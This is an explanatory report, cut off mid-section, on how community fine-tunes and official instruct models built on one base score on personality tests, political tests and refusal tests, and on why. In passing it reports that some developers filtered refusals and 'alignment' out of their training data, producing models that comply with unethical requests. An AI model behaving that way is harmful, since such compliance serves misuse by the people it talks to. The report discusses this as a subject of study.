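# Personality and Value Measurements Across Community Fine-Tunes of a Single Open Base Model

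## Base models, community fine-tunes and the tests given to them

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its developer first trains it to predict the next token in a very large collection of books, articles and web pages. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. A base model can continue almost any text but makes a poor conversation partner, so developers train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. The version the original developer releases after this further training is the official instruct model.

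Since 2023, Meta, Mistral AI and other companies have published the weights of some of their base models, the billions of learned numbers that determine a model's output. Anyone with the weights and a few graphics processors can train the model further on different examples, and the result is a community fine-tune. Meta trained Llama-2-chat from its base model Llama 2 7B (7B stands for seven billion weights), and a group of university researchers trained Vicuna from the same base. Mistral 7B is the base of Mistral's own instruct model and of OpenHermes, Dolphin and NeuralChat. Models that share a base are called siblings.

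Researchers have given these models personality questionnaires, political tests and moral dilemmas, and have counted how often each one refuses a request. Siblings share their pretraining but often have different profiles. The differences may come from later training, particularly the examples each model learned from, but this is hard to establish because siblings differ in several respects at once, and a test written for people may not measure anything stable in a model. The term "measured character" therefore refers to the profile a model receives from a set of tests, whether or not that profile reflects a stable trait.

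### From base model to chat model

*Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of psychological testing on language models, describes a model as a function that takes the text so far and returns a probability for every possible next token. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This objective does not favour helpfulness or a single voice. *Hermes 3 Technical Report* (Teknium, Quesnelle and Guang, 2024) notes that a base model learns to write news articles, 1990s web pages and impassioned forum posts, and that ordinary users find this range hard to control.

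Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the prediction task and changes the text. Each training example pairs a prompt x with an example answer, whose tokens are y₁, y₂ and so on, and the trainer adjusts the weights to reduce

loss = −[log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + log P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + …]

The loss falls as the example answer becomes more probable. Trainers commonly leave the prompt's tokens out of the loss so that the model learns to write answers rather than imitate users. The training data for Hermes 3, a family of community fine-tunes, contained about 270 million answer tokens, which counted towards the loss, and about 120 million instruction tokens, which did not. The model can lower the loss by reproducing any pattern that runs through the example answers, whether in length, tone, opinion or readiness to refuse.

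Some developers then use preference optimisation, which needs two answers to the same prompt and a judgement of which is better. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *SOLAR 10.7B*, store this data as triples of prompt, chosen answer and rejected answer. They made their mathematics triples without a human judge by rephrasing the questions and answers in an existing problem set, then labelling the rephrased answer as chosen and the original as rejected. For other data, people or a stronger AI model rank the answers.

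In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer trains a second model to predict people's rankings and then trains the chat model to score well with it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the second model. Let P₀ stand for a frozen copy of the model as it was before this stage, and let

m(y) = log P(y | x) − log P₀(y | x)

which measures how much more probable an answer y has become since then. DPO reduces

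loss = −log σ( β × [m(chosen) − m(rejected)] )

where σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The larger β is, the smaller the shift away from P₀ that brings the loss down. SFT pulls a model towards whole answers, whereas DPO widens the gap between two answers, so its effect depends on what the chosen answers have and the rejected ones lack. If the chosen answers in a dataset are warmer as well as more accurate, the model may become warmer too, even though nobody set out to make it so.

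Open release matters because both stages change the weights, and someone who can reach a model only through a company's website can change little besides the prompt. In March 2023, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford showed in *Alpaca* (2023) how cheap further training had become for anyone with the weights. They started from 175 human-written instructions and answers, had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 generate 52,000 more in the same style, and fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 7B on them in three hours on eight processors. The data cost under $500 and the training under $100. *Vicuna* (2023), LMSYS's announcement of another LLaMA fine-tune that month, reports that pretraining LLaMA 7B took 82,000 processor-hours. Alpaca's fine-tuning took only about 24, since Meta had already done the pretraining.

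Later projects have used much more computing time. The smallest Hermes 3 model took 147 processor-hours. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports 71,616 hours on newer chips for the largest Hermes 4 model.

### The main siblings and their data

LMSYS trained the first version of Vicuna on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted on the website ShareGPT. Version 1.5 used a new base model, Llama 2, and about 125,000 ShareGPT conversations, according to LMSYS's *Vicuna Model Card*, the documentation page for the released weights. For both versions, people wrote the prompts and ChatGPT wrote the answers that the model learned to reproduce.

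Three community models start from Mistral 7B. Teknium reports training *OpenHermes 2.5* on 1,000,000 entries, most of them generated by GPT-4. Hartford describes training *Dolphin 2.1* on an open imitation of Microsoft's Orca dataset, which consists of explanations by GPT-4, and adding the Airoboros dataset for creativity. He filtered the data to remove what he calls "alignment and bias", and he warns that the model will comply even with unethical requests. According to *Neural-Chat-v3-1*, Intel trained NeuralChat with SFT on SlimOrca, a set of reasoning traces written with GPT-4, followed by DPO on Intel's own Orca DPO Pairs. Kim and colleagues, who used the same pairs for SOLAR, count 12,900 of them.

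Developers trained the official models in more varied ways. For Llama-2-chat, Meta had people write example answers and rank the model's outputs, then applied RLHF. Mistral AI fine-tuned its first 7B instruct model on public instruction datasets.

| Base | Model | Training examples and who wrote them | Preference optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 1 | Alpaca | 52,000 examples by text-davinci-003, grown from 175 human-written ones | No |
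| LLaMA 1 | Vicuna (original) | About 70,000 shared conversations; answers by ChatGPT | None described |
| LLaMA 1 | WizardLM | Instructions that ChatGPT rewrote into harder ones; answers by ChatGPT | None described |
| Llama 2 | Llama-2-chat (official) | Answers by human annotators, with some public instruction data | Yes, RLHF on human rankings |
| Llama 2 | Vicuna v1.5 | About 125,000 shared conversations; answers by ChatGPT | None described |
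| Mistral 7B | Mistral-Instruct v0.1 (official) | Public instruction datasets | None described |
| Mistral 7B | OpenHermes 2.5 | 1,000,000 entries, mainly by GPT-4 | None described |
| Mistral 7B | Dolphin 2.1 | Orca-style explanations plus Airoboros, filtered to make the model more compliant | None described |
| Mistral 7B | NeuralChat v3-1 | SlimOrca, written with GPT-4 | Yes, DPO on 12,900 pairs |
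| Llama 3.1 | Llama 3.1 Instruct (official) | Human-written and model-written examples | Yes, including DPO |
| Llama 3.1 | Hermes 3 (8B, 70B, 405B) | About 390 million tokens, part collected and part newly generated; refusals removed | DPO for the 8B only |
| Llama 3.1 | Hermes 4 (70B, 405B) | About 5 million samples and 19 billion tokens, mostly model-written | None described |

Almost every community model here was trained on distilled data, meaning answers written by another model, and until 2024 that model usually came from OpenAI. Vicuna and OpenHermes therefore share an influence that does not come from their base models. The developers of Dolphin and Hermes 3 filtered their data to make refusals less likely, while LMSYS mentions only removing some inappropriate or low-quality conversations from Vicuna's data.

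Models with the same family name can differ in their base model or training stages. The two Vicunas in the table have different bases. Teknium and colleagues trained the 14B Hermes 4 from Alibaba's Qwen3, so it does not share a base with the 70B and 405B models. In Hermes 3, DPO brought a moderate benefit at 8B but a negligible one at the larger sizes, so the developers released the larger models after SFT, without DPO.

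### How a test becomes a score

A psychological test consists of items, which are questions or statements that draw a scorable response. Ye and colleagues say a test must be reliable, meaning that its results repeat across occasions, contexts and raters, and valid, meaning that it measures the quality it claims to measure. Psychologists established the reliability and validity of the common questionnaires by studying people, so neither can be assumed for language models.

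The Big Five Inventory (BFI) has 44 items and yields scores for openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In *Open Models, Closed Minds?*, La Cava and Tagarelli (2024) gave it to 12 open models. They put the items to each model separately and in random order. In each prompt, they announced a personality assessment, listed five options from "Disagree strongly" to "Agree strongly", asked for the one that fit best "without overthinking", and then presented one statement beginning "I see myself as someone who…". They repeated the whole test at two temperatures (temperature controls how random the choice of each token is).

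The item "is talkative" measures extraversion. If the model outputs "Agree a little", the tester records a 4. The item "is sometimes shy, inhibited" also measures extraversion, but agreeing with it indicates lower extraversion, so the tester subtracts the answer from 6. "Agree a little" then counts as 6 − 4 = 2. Extraversion has eight items, three of them reversed in this way. A model with the following (invented) answers would score 3.6.

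| Extraversion item | Answer | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Is talkative | 4 | 4 |
| Is reserved (reversed) | 3 | 3 |
| Is full of energy | 4 | 4 |
| Generates a lot of enthusiasm | 5 | 5 |
| Tends to be quiet (reversed) | 2 | 4 |
| Has an assertive personality | 3 | 3 |
| Is sometimes shy, inhibited (reversed) | 4 | 2 |
| Is outgoing, sociable | 4 | 4 |
| Average | | 3.6 |

Reversed items guard against a respondent who agrees with everything, but in the BFI they do so only partly, and more for some traits than others. Two of the ten openness items are reversed, compared with four of the nine agreeableness items. A model that outputs "Agree strongly" to all 44 statements therefore gets 4.2 for openness and 3.2 for agreeableness, which could be mistaken for a personality profile.

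The Political Compass Test (PCT) presents 62 statements with four options each, from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Its website converts the full set of answers into an economic score and a social score, each from −10 to +10. Negative scores indicate economically left or socially libertarian views, and positive scores indicate economically right or socially authoritarian views. The test has no neutral option, so when a chat model replies that it holds no political opinions, the tester has to ask again, assign the reply to the nearest option or drop the item. Each choice can change the final score.

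A refusal count measures behaviour instead of self-description. The tester sends a fixed set of prompts and counts how many the model refuses. For RefusalBench, Teknium and colleagues wrote 166 prompts in 32 categories of request that leading models tend to refuse, and used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether each reply was a refusal. Higher published scores mean fewer refusals, except in three categories (specific harm to minors, exploitation and human trafficking, and suicide or self-harm), where a refusal earns the point. A model that never refused would therefore not get full marks, and two models with the same refusal rate can have different scores depending on which prompts they refused.

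Most of this testing concerns chat models. A base model has not been trained to respond to instructions, so a chat-style questionnaire does not suit it well. Ye and colleagues advise testers to allow for this difference when they design prompts.

### What a sibling comparison holds fixed

Llama-2-chat 7B and Vicuna 7B v1.5 were pretrained on the same text and have the same architecture (the number and arrangement of the network's layers) and size, so none of these can by itself explain a gap between their scores. This is an advantage over comparing, say, a Llama model with a Gemma model, where all of these can differ. The advantage holds only for models of the same size, and several studies test Llama-2-chat at 13B as well as 7B.

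Fine-tunes of the same base model can still differ in both training data and training method. Human annotators wrote much of Llama-2-chat's instruction data, while ChatGPT generated the answers Vicuna was trained on. Llama-2-chat also went through RLHF, unlike Vicuna. If the two models differ in agreeableness, either the data or the RLHF could be the reason.

Ordinary capability benchmarks suggest that the preference stage can matter more than a change of instruction data. Kim and colleagues trained several versions of SOLAR from the same starting weights. Adding the OpenOrca dataset to the SFT stage lowered the score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions, from 60.1 to 58.5. Applying DPO with a general preference dataset to one of the SFT models raised its TruthfulQA score from 57.9 to 72.0 and lowered its score on grade-school mathematics from 64.1 to 58.8.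 These are not personality scores, and the effect on personality may differ in size, but the results make it unsafe to assume that preference optimisation makes only minor changes.

Training settings vary too, and developers choose them for reasons unrelated to character. LMSYS built Vicuna on Alpaca's training code but raised the maximum length of a training text from 512 tokens to 2,048, so even these two early LLaMA models differ in more than their data. The number of passes through the data also changes the model somewhat. Teknium and colleagues published scores for the 70B Hermes 3 after each of four passes through the same data. Between the first pass and the last, its score for following precise instructions rose from 76.5 to 86.6, while its average on a set of common-sense and knowledge tests fell from 76.9 to 73.6. They released the version from the third pass because it had the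 best combined result. Kim and colleagues averaged the weights of separately trained models, so the version they released did not come from a single training run.

The text surrounding each question can also affect a model's answers. A chat template is fixed markup that shows where each turn begins and ends and whose turn it is. It usually includes a place for a system message, an opening instruction that applies to the whole conversation. OpenHermes and Dolphin both use a template called ChatML. Hartford's standard system message describes the model as a helpful AI assistant, whereas Teknium's sample message for OpenHermes describes "a conscious sentient superintelligent artificial intelligence" that experiences emotions. Teknium offers this message only as an example, and users can leave the system message out. A tester who copied it from the model card and then asked whether the model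 "can be moody" would be measuring the effect of the message as much as the model.

An empty system message is not a neutral condition either. With one, the largest Hermes 3 does not always take on the role of a helpful assistant. Its successor reacts to even smaller changes. When Teknium and colleagues replaced the word "assistant" with "me" in the marker that opens the model's turn and used a suitable system message, the model responded in a more personal voice with fewer disclaimers. La Cava and Tagarelli gave each model its own template, which is sensible because a model may behave oddly in a format it never saw in training, but it means that fine-tunes of the same base model do not receive identical input.

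A gap between an official and a community model reflects everything that changed after pretraining, plus any effect of the test set-up, so it can't be attributed to instruction data alone. Mistral-Instruct v0.1 and OpenHermes 2.5 have the same base and no described preference stage, so their data explain more of any gap between them, although their settings and templates still differ. Isolating the effect of the data requires training the same base twice and changing only the examples.

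These comparisons assume that the models share a base, which a published label may not establish. La Cava and Tagarelli list SOLAR 10.7B, from the South Korean company Upstage, under Llama 2, alongside Llama-2-chat and Vicuna. Kim and colleagues, who built SOLAR, used the Llama 2 architecture but the pretrained weights of Mistral 7B. They copied this 32-layer network, removed the last eight layers from the original and the first eight from the copy, and joined the remaining layers into a 48-layer network. This initially reduced performance, so they pretrained the enlarged model further before any instruction training.

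SOLAR uses Llama 2's architecture, but its initial weights came from Mistral 7B. Treating it as a sibling of Llama-2-chat would therefore count a difference in pretraining as an effect of fine-tuning, which sibling comparisons are supposed to avoid. La Cava and Tagarelli mention the Mistral weights in an appendix, as one possible reason why SOLAR imitates assigned personalities better than Llama-2-chat 7B, but in the same passage they treat it as a model built on Llama 2. SOLAR doesn't quite belong with the Mistral models either, because it has more layers and extra pretraining, so it is best left out of both groups. Its closest relative among the models they tested is probably NeuralChat, which also descends from Mistral 7B and was trained on the same Orca DPO Pairs.

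A study can also misidentify a model's version or training data. La Cava and Tagarelli list Dolphin 2.1 among their models and attribute part of its skill at imitating personalities to Samantha, a dataset meant to add empathy. Hartford's description of version 2.1 does not mention Samantha, but the description of version 2.2.1 lists it as an addition, along with some WizardLM data. La Cava and Tagarelli either tested a different version from the one they list or attributed the model's behaviour to data it was not trained on.

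## Four explanations of why models built on one base score differently or alike

Even when a study has identified every model correctly, two models built on the same base can score differently for several reasons. Any explanation must also account for similar scores, because chat models from many companies, built on different bases, tend to land on the same side of political tests. Researchers have offered four explanations. First, later training may create the character. Second, pretraining may supply it and later training may only make it visible. Third, the models may have learned from a common teacher. Fourth, the scores may mostly reflect how each model handles multiple-choice questions. Rozado (2024), in *The political preferences of LLMs*, discusses all four and endorses none of the first three.

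### Later training creates the character

Rozado gave the same political tests to chat models and a few base models. Most of the chat models scored left of centre, while the base models scored near the centre, about where random answers would put them. The simplest explanation is that fine-tuning caused the leaning. He also showed that fine-tuning can do this by training versions of GPT-3.5 on left-leaning or right-leaning writing, which shifted their scores accordingly.

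Rozado warns against reading his findings as evidence that companies deliberately give their models political views. He suggests that instructions to annotators, or the cultural norms around them, shape the example answers, and that a model may generalise from these to political questions the examples didn't cover, without anyone intending it.

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, make the case in more detail by following models through training. They define a model's value on a topic, such as immigration, as the average probability that its free-text answers support it, oppose it or stay neutral. By this measure, the models' values shifted early in SFT, and the same base model took different stances depending on which instruction dataset it was trained on. Training on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, made models more neutral, whereas training on Alpaca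 made them more supportive. The people who compiled these datasets wanted to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them opinions about immigration.

Preference optimisation on popular datasets then changed the models' stances little. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to a small "value gap", meaning that the chosen and rejected answers usually take much the same stance and differ in length, tone or style. A model learns little from such pairs about which stance to take on immigration, for example. When they built pairs with opposite stances, DPO did shift the models towards the chosen stance, but only partly when that stance went against what SFT had taught.

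The weakness in this case is the evidence about base models. A score near the centre can come from moderate opinions, strong opinions that cancel out, or answers unrelated to the questions. The base models Rozado tested often answered incoherently, and he calls those results inconclusive. A base model that shows no leaning on a test may still have one. Bhatia and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training.

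If later training creates the character, models that share a base but were trained on different examples should differ in ways that reflect those examples. Models trained on the same examples should score alike even if their bases differ. Llama-2-chat and Vicuna share a base but little of their later training, so a large gap between their scores would not be surprising.

### Pretraining supplies the character and tuning makes it visible

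Rozado grants that the political leaning could come from the pretraining text and emerge only after fine-tuning, even if the fine-tuning itself is politically neutral. A base model given a survey question may not answer it, and may instead continue with another survey question or a forum argument about surveys. Once the model has learned to answer, the opinions that pretraining made most probable can appear in its answers.

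Research on instruction-following gives this idea some support. In *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, An, Kim and Kim (2024) fine-tuned base models on answers without the instructions. The models responded to new instructions almost as well as models trained on both. An and colleagues infer that base models already learn to process instructions during pretraining, perhaps from question-and-answer threads on the web, and that tuning mainly teaches them what a reply looks like. Their work builds on LIMA, which fine-tuned a model on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, and URIAL, which put a few examples in the prompt without changing the weights. If so little training can turn a base model into an assistant, much of the assistant's behavior must come from the base model.

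Being able to answer is different from having an opinion, however, and another experiment by An and colleagues illustrates the difference. They added refusals to the training answers, again without the requests that prompted them. Each refusal explained the safety policy behind it. The models then refused many unsafe requests they had never seen. They could already match a new request to a policy, but they learned the policy and the habit of refusing from the added examples. Character may divide in a similar way, with models gaining the understanding in pretraining and the disposition in tuning.

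*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) makes the strongest case that fine-tuned models inherit biases from their base. It studies cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment described by its survival rate to the same treatment described by its death rate. The paper argues that pretraining gives a model latent biases and that fine-tuning affects how much they show in its answers. This would explain why a chat model can have a stronger measured bias than its base without having learned the bias from its instruction data.

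To test the idea, Itzhak and colleagues swapped instruction datasets between base models. The resulting models' cognitive biases grouped more clearly by base model than by dataset, and the same was true of community fine-tunes of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. That last comparison is close to the one in this report, but political opinions and self-described personality may not behave like cognitive biases.

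*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) finds that base models pass on values to reward models, the second models that RLHF uses to predict people's rankings. Developers usually make a reward model by further training a language model. Christian and colleagues trained reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical preference data and compared how they scored one-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about freedom and achievement, and the Gemma-based models to words about love and relationships. The pretrained versions of Llama and Gemma differed in the same way. More preference data narrowed the gap, but a developer's choice of base model still affects the reward model's values to some extent.

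The mathematics of RLHF gives a reason to expect earlier leanings to last. Let P₀ again be the model before the preference stage, and let r(y) be the reward for answer y. RLHF normally includes a penalty for moving away from P₀, and with that penalty the ideal result of training is

P(y | x) = P₀(y | x) × exp(k × r(y)) / Z

where k sets how much the reward counts and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing the formula for answer a by the formula for answer b removes Z:

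P(a | x) / P(b | x) = [P₀(a | x) / P₀(b | x)] × exp(k × [r(a) − r(b)])

If both answers earn the same reward, the last factor equals 1 and the odds don't change. For example, if a model was three times as likely to argue for a tax as against it before fine-tuning, it still will be afterwards.

This argument gives limited support to the case for pretraining, because the formula shows that earlier leanings tend to persist but not which stage produced them. P₀ is normally the model after SFT, so the leaning that survives may have come from SFT. Bhatia and colleagues use the same anchoring to explain why the values set by SFT last through the preference stage.

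A middle position is that tuning develops a weak tendency already present in the base model, rather than creating the tendency from nothing or uncovering a finished one. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) supports this for cases where a cue in the prompt, such as a user's suggested answer, pulls a model towards a different answer. Base models almost never followed these cues, but their internal activations contained a weak version of the pattern associated with following them. Alignment tuning strengthened and reorganised that pattern until it affected the answers.

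If the pretraining explanation is right, models built on the same base should share a pattern of scores and differ mainly in how strongly they show it. The pattern should change with a new base but not with new instruction data.

### A shared teacher makes siblings alike

A third explanation is that later training still creates a model's character, but by copying it from other models. Most community models are trained on distilled data, which is text generated by another model. Rozado suggests that ChatGPT, as the first widely popular chat model, may have passed on its left-leaning answers through such data, which would explain the uniform political results.

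Most of this data concerns code, mathematics and homework rather than politics, but *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to think that this doesn't matter. Liu and colleagues trained pairs of teacher models to favour the survey answers of opposing groups, such as Democrats and Republicans. They then fine-tuned smaller models on the teachers' answers to ordinary questions in mathematics, common-sense reasoning and general knowledge.

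The students differed on opinion questions in the same direction as their teachers, although their training data contained no such questions. This happened even when student and teacher came from different model families. Training on a million GPT-4 answers about unrelated subjects could therefore pass on some of GPT-4's leanings. But Liu and colleagues chose teachers with clear, opposed preferences, so their experiment shows that leanings can spread this way, but not how much ChatGPT's leanings spread.

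Rozado doubts that training on ChatGPT's text could explain all his results. He would find it surprising if every model he tested had learned from that text, or if it had influenced each model enough to determine its politics. Llama-2-chat is a useful check because human annotators wrote much of its instruction data. If it leans the same way as Vicuna, ChatGPT's answers can't fully explain the lean they share.

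What a student model learns also seems to depend on which version of the teacher wrote the answers and what people asked it. OpenAI's models wrote the answers in both WildChat and the original Alpaca data, yet the two datasets led the same base model to different stances. Bhatia and colleagues link WildChat's neutrality to GPT-3.5's tendency to avoid taking positions, and Alpaca's supportiveness to the agreeableness common in synthetic instruction data.

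If a shared teacher explains the likeness, models trained on its outputs should score alike even when their base models differ. Vicuna v1.5 and OpenHermes 2.5 should resemble OpenAI's models and each other. Vicuna should also score closer to ChatGPT than to its sibling Llama-2-chat, whereas the pretraining explanation predicts the opposite.

### The scores mostly record how a model handles the question

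Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) point out in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* that people worry about the politics of chatbots because millions use them, but those users rarely give a chatbot a questionnaire. When they gave models the statements from the Political Compass Test (PCT) without requiring a choice, the models often responded that they had no opinions or argued both sides. Most earlier testers had instead instructed the model to pick an option. Röttger and colleagues object that if a model takes sides only when forced, its choice is a poor basis for conclusions about the model.

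They also found that the answers changed when they reworded the instruction to choose, when they slightly paraphrased the question, and when the models wrote freely, for example in a blog post. They conclude that such tests may not be reliable.

Röttger and colleagues still allow that models may have default opinions. They place the models they tested somewhere between a single stable persona and a collection of many possible characters, with the prompt affecting which one appears. A model gave the same answer to some statements however they asked, but its answers to others varied. They recommend "local rather than global" claims, meaning that a tester should report how a model answers in a particular setting, not its general politics.

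Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable*, raise the same problem for personality and values questionnaires. An answer may reflect a lasting property of the model or just a likely continuation of the prompt. Their most telling check is whether a model reverses its answer when a statement is negated. A respondent who agrees with "I enjoy parties" should disagree with "I don't enjoy parties", but most of the models they tested did little better than chance. Changing the order of "yes" and "no" is a weaker check, because a model that says yes to everything will pass it.

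Fine-tuning can change how readily a model agrees, declines or follows formatting instructions. Any of these changes can shift its score without changing its opinions. If the scores mostly reflect such habits, rewording the questions should shrink, widen or reverse the gap between two sibling models, and differences in chat template could affect scores as much as differences in training data.

The same explanation can account for similar scores. Shu and colleagues found that reliability was more closely related to a model's family than to its size. Models built on the same base may therefore get similar profiles because they have similar trouble with the questions, and a tester could mistake this for inherited character. Itzhak and colleagues partly avoid this mistake because each of their scores compares a biased version of a question with a neutral one, so a habit that affects both equally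 cancels out. Ordinary BFI and PCT scores don't have this control.

Rozado responds to the charge that political tests are "spinning arrows" that give random results. He accepts that forcing models to choose an option is a problem and recommends studying open-ended answers as well. But he rejects the charge of randomness because his results leaned in a similar direction across repeated runs, models and tests, even though he varied the wording around each question. He also argues that a preference for options in a certain position is unlikely to explain the results, because different tests order their options differently and random answers give scores near the centre.

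His reply answers the claim that the results are random well, although one of his tests, the Nolan Test, classified most of the same chat models as moderates. The findings of Röttger and colleagues even support him on the direction of the results. They tested two models with paraphrased questions, and both moved a long way within the left-libertarian quarter of the PCT but never left it.

A consistent direction is enough to support the claim that chat models tend to lean left on these tests, but not enough for most comparisons between models built on the same base. If Vicuna and Llama-2-chat both fall in the left-libertarian quadrant, comparing them depends on how far out each one lies, and that distance changes with the wording. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites Rozado's finding of consistent direction to justify using the PCT, but limits its conclusions to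 positions on that test. This seems sensible, since it accounts for both the consistent direction and the sensitivity to wording.

### Where the explanations part

More than one explanation can apply to the same score. For instance, pretraining might set the general direction of a model's score, while the model's answering habits determine its exact value. A test is useful only if the explanations imply different results.

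| Point of disagreement | Later training creates the character | Pretraining supplies it | A shared teacher spreads it | Question format drives the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are scores stable when the wording changes? | Broadly yes | Broadly yes | Broadly yes | No, apart from fixed answering habits |
| Does the content of the training data matter? | Yes, it sets the direction | Only a little; it affects how strongly the pattern shows | Yes, but who wrote it matters more than its subject | Only if it changes how the model answers tests |
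| Do siblings resemble their teacher? | Yes, if the examples contain its views | Only if the base already did | Yes, even across different bases | Mainly in answering style |
| Do scores track behaviour? | They should | They should | They should | Hardly at all |

If a gap between models' scores disappears when the tester rewords the questions, there is little to explain, so the tester has to check for this first. Repeating the test word for word is not enough.

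Researchers can test whether content matters by training separate copies of two base models on each of two datasets, as Itzhak and colleagues did. If models that share a dataset score more alike than models that share a base, later training is the stronger influence, and if the reverse is true, pretraining is. But datasets differ in length, tone and format as well as in opinion. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the survey questions the same and varying only the share of training answers that match each group's majority view. If scores follow that share, format alone can't explain them.

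A teacher's influence is harder to isolate. The clearest test would be to train copies of one base on different teachers' answers to the same prompts, then repeat this with another base. Even then, the base may have been pretrained on text from a teacher. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* notes that Alibaba used earlier Qwen instruct models to filter the pretraining data for Qwen2.5 and to generate some of it. For a base like that, the effects of pretraining and of a teacher partly overlap.

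The hardest test for the questionnaires is whether their scores predict behaviour. If format drives the scores, a high agreeableness score indicates very little about how a model will treat a user. The other explanations make some link between scores and behaviour likely but don't guarantee it. Fine-tuning could teach a model to describe itself as kind without making its replies kinder, or to deny having political opinions while still taking sides in its essays. A mismatch between scores and behaviour would therefore count against the questionnaire, but it would not show that later training had left the model's character unchanged.

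## Whether the tests are reliable enough to compare two fine-tunes

Suppose Vicuna scores 0.3 points higher than Llama-2-chat for agreeableness on the five-point BFI scale. Before attributing that gap to training data or RLHF, a tester needs to know how much each score would change under a different but equally reasonable prompt. If the scores change by half a point, the gap may be due to the prompt's wording. Four studies from 2023 and 2024 measured these changes, and three of them tested both base and chat versions of Llama 2.

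### Punctuation, spacing and negation

Shu and colleagues tested 17 models, including Llama 2 and Llama-2-chat at 7B and 13B, on 693 statements from 39 psychological instruments. Each prompt contained the statement, a question asking whether the model agreed, an instruction to reply only "Yes" or "No", and the word "Answer:" followed by a line break. The models generated one token per prompt at temperature 0, which removes nearly all chance variation. Shu and colleagues then changed details of the prompts that don't affect the meaning and counted how many answers stayed the same.

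| Change to the prompt | 7B base | 7B chat | 13B base | 13B chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Answer?" instead of "Answer:" | 0% | 33% | 2% | 8% |
| Nothing after the colon | 81% | 80% | 34% | 86% |
| One space after the colon | 0% | 77% | 0% | 84% |
| Two spaces after the colon | 55% | 71% | 37% | 86% |
| "Response:" instead of "Answer:" | 17% | 67% | 54% | 83% |

Random yes/no answers would match about half the time, so several of these figures are worse than chance. The lowest seem to come from missing answers rather than reversed ones. With the question mark, only 3% of the 13B base model's replies were valid, and Shu and colleagues appear to have counted the rest as changes. The 7B chat model, by contrast, gave a valid answer 94% of the time but kept only 33% of its original answers, so the question mark made it switch about six in ten answers between yes and no.

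Apart from the question mark, the changes in the table left 67% to 86% of the chat models' answers unchanged. The chat models were usually more consistent than their base models, partly because they were better able to produce a yes or a no. Comparing a base model with its chat version can therefore measure how well they follow the answer format more than it measures their opinions. The prompts that Shu and colleagues print also contain no chat markup, which may have made Llama-2-chat look less consistent than it is in its usual format.

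Models had more trouble with changes of content. Shu and colleagues ran four checks on 15 of the models, testing whether answers stayed consistent when the options were reversed, when "True" and "False" replaced "Yes" and "No", when a negative word was added to the statement, and when the statement was rephrased to mean the opposite. Most models handled the reversed options reasonably well, but ten, including all four Llama 2 models, were near chance or worse on negation. Shu and colleagues chose 60% on all four checks as the minimum for a consistent persona, and only Flan-T5-XL, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reached it. Telling a model that it was "a normal person" made its answers to negated statements less consistent on average.

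### The pull of option "A"

Many researchers label the answers A, B, C and so on, and read off the probability the model gives to each letter. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, tested this method on 43 models with 25 questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every year. They shuffled the answers among the letters and measured

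A-bias = P(model picks "A") − 1/k

where k is the number of options. With two options, a model that ignores the letters has an A-bias of 0, and one that always picks "A" has an A-bias of 0.5. Every model had a substantial bias. It was strongest in models of a few billion parameters or fewer, and about as strong in instruction-tuned models as in base models.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues corrected for models' bias toward particular answer letters by asking each question with the answers in every possible order and averaging the probability given to each answer. (For questions with more than six answers they used at most 5,000 orders, and for OpenAI's models at most 50.) For example, a hypothetical model might give "A" a probability of 80% whatever the question. It would seem to agree 80% of the time when "agree" is option A, and 20% of the time when "disagree" is option A. The average is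 50%, so the apparent opinion disappears.

After correction, the base models gave nearly equal probability to every answer, regardless of their size or the question. The tuned models' answers varied more from question to question, so tuning had made them somewhat responsive to content. Their answers were still closer to an even split than to those of the US population, and even GPT-4 was closer to the population on only 6 of the 25 questions. Correction also removed most of the differences between models in how closely they matched particular groups of Americans.

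Census questions are an odd test of opinion because a language model has no sex or health insurance to report, so an even split is a fair answer. But Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same general pattern in two sets of about 1,500 and 2,300 opinion survey questions.

Averaging the two orders also shrinks real preferences, so an even split after correction doesn't prove that a model has none. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model's preference alone would make "agree" three times as likely as "disagree", and that being option A multiplies an answer's odds by 20. The odds of agreeing are then 60 to 1 when "agree" is option A and 3 to 20 when it is option B, or 98% and 13%. The average is 56%, compared with 75% from the preference alone. Correction could therefore almost hide a moderate preference in a base model with a strong position bias.

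### Wording effects that differ between siblings

People's answers to survey questions shift with the wording. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether models' answers shift in the same way. They used 2,578 pairs of original and altered questions from US opinion surveys and drew 50 answers per question from each of nine models. Six were Llama 2 and Llama-2-chat, each at three sizes. Another was Solar, Upstage's instruction-tuned version of Llama 2 70B (not the SOLAR 10.7B built from Mistral 7B).

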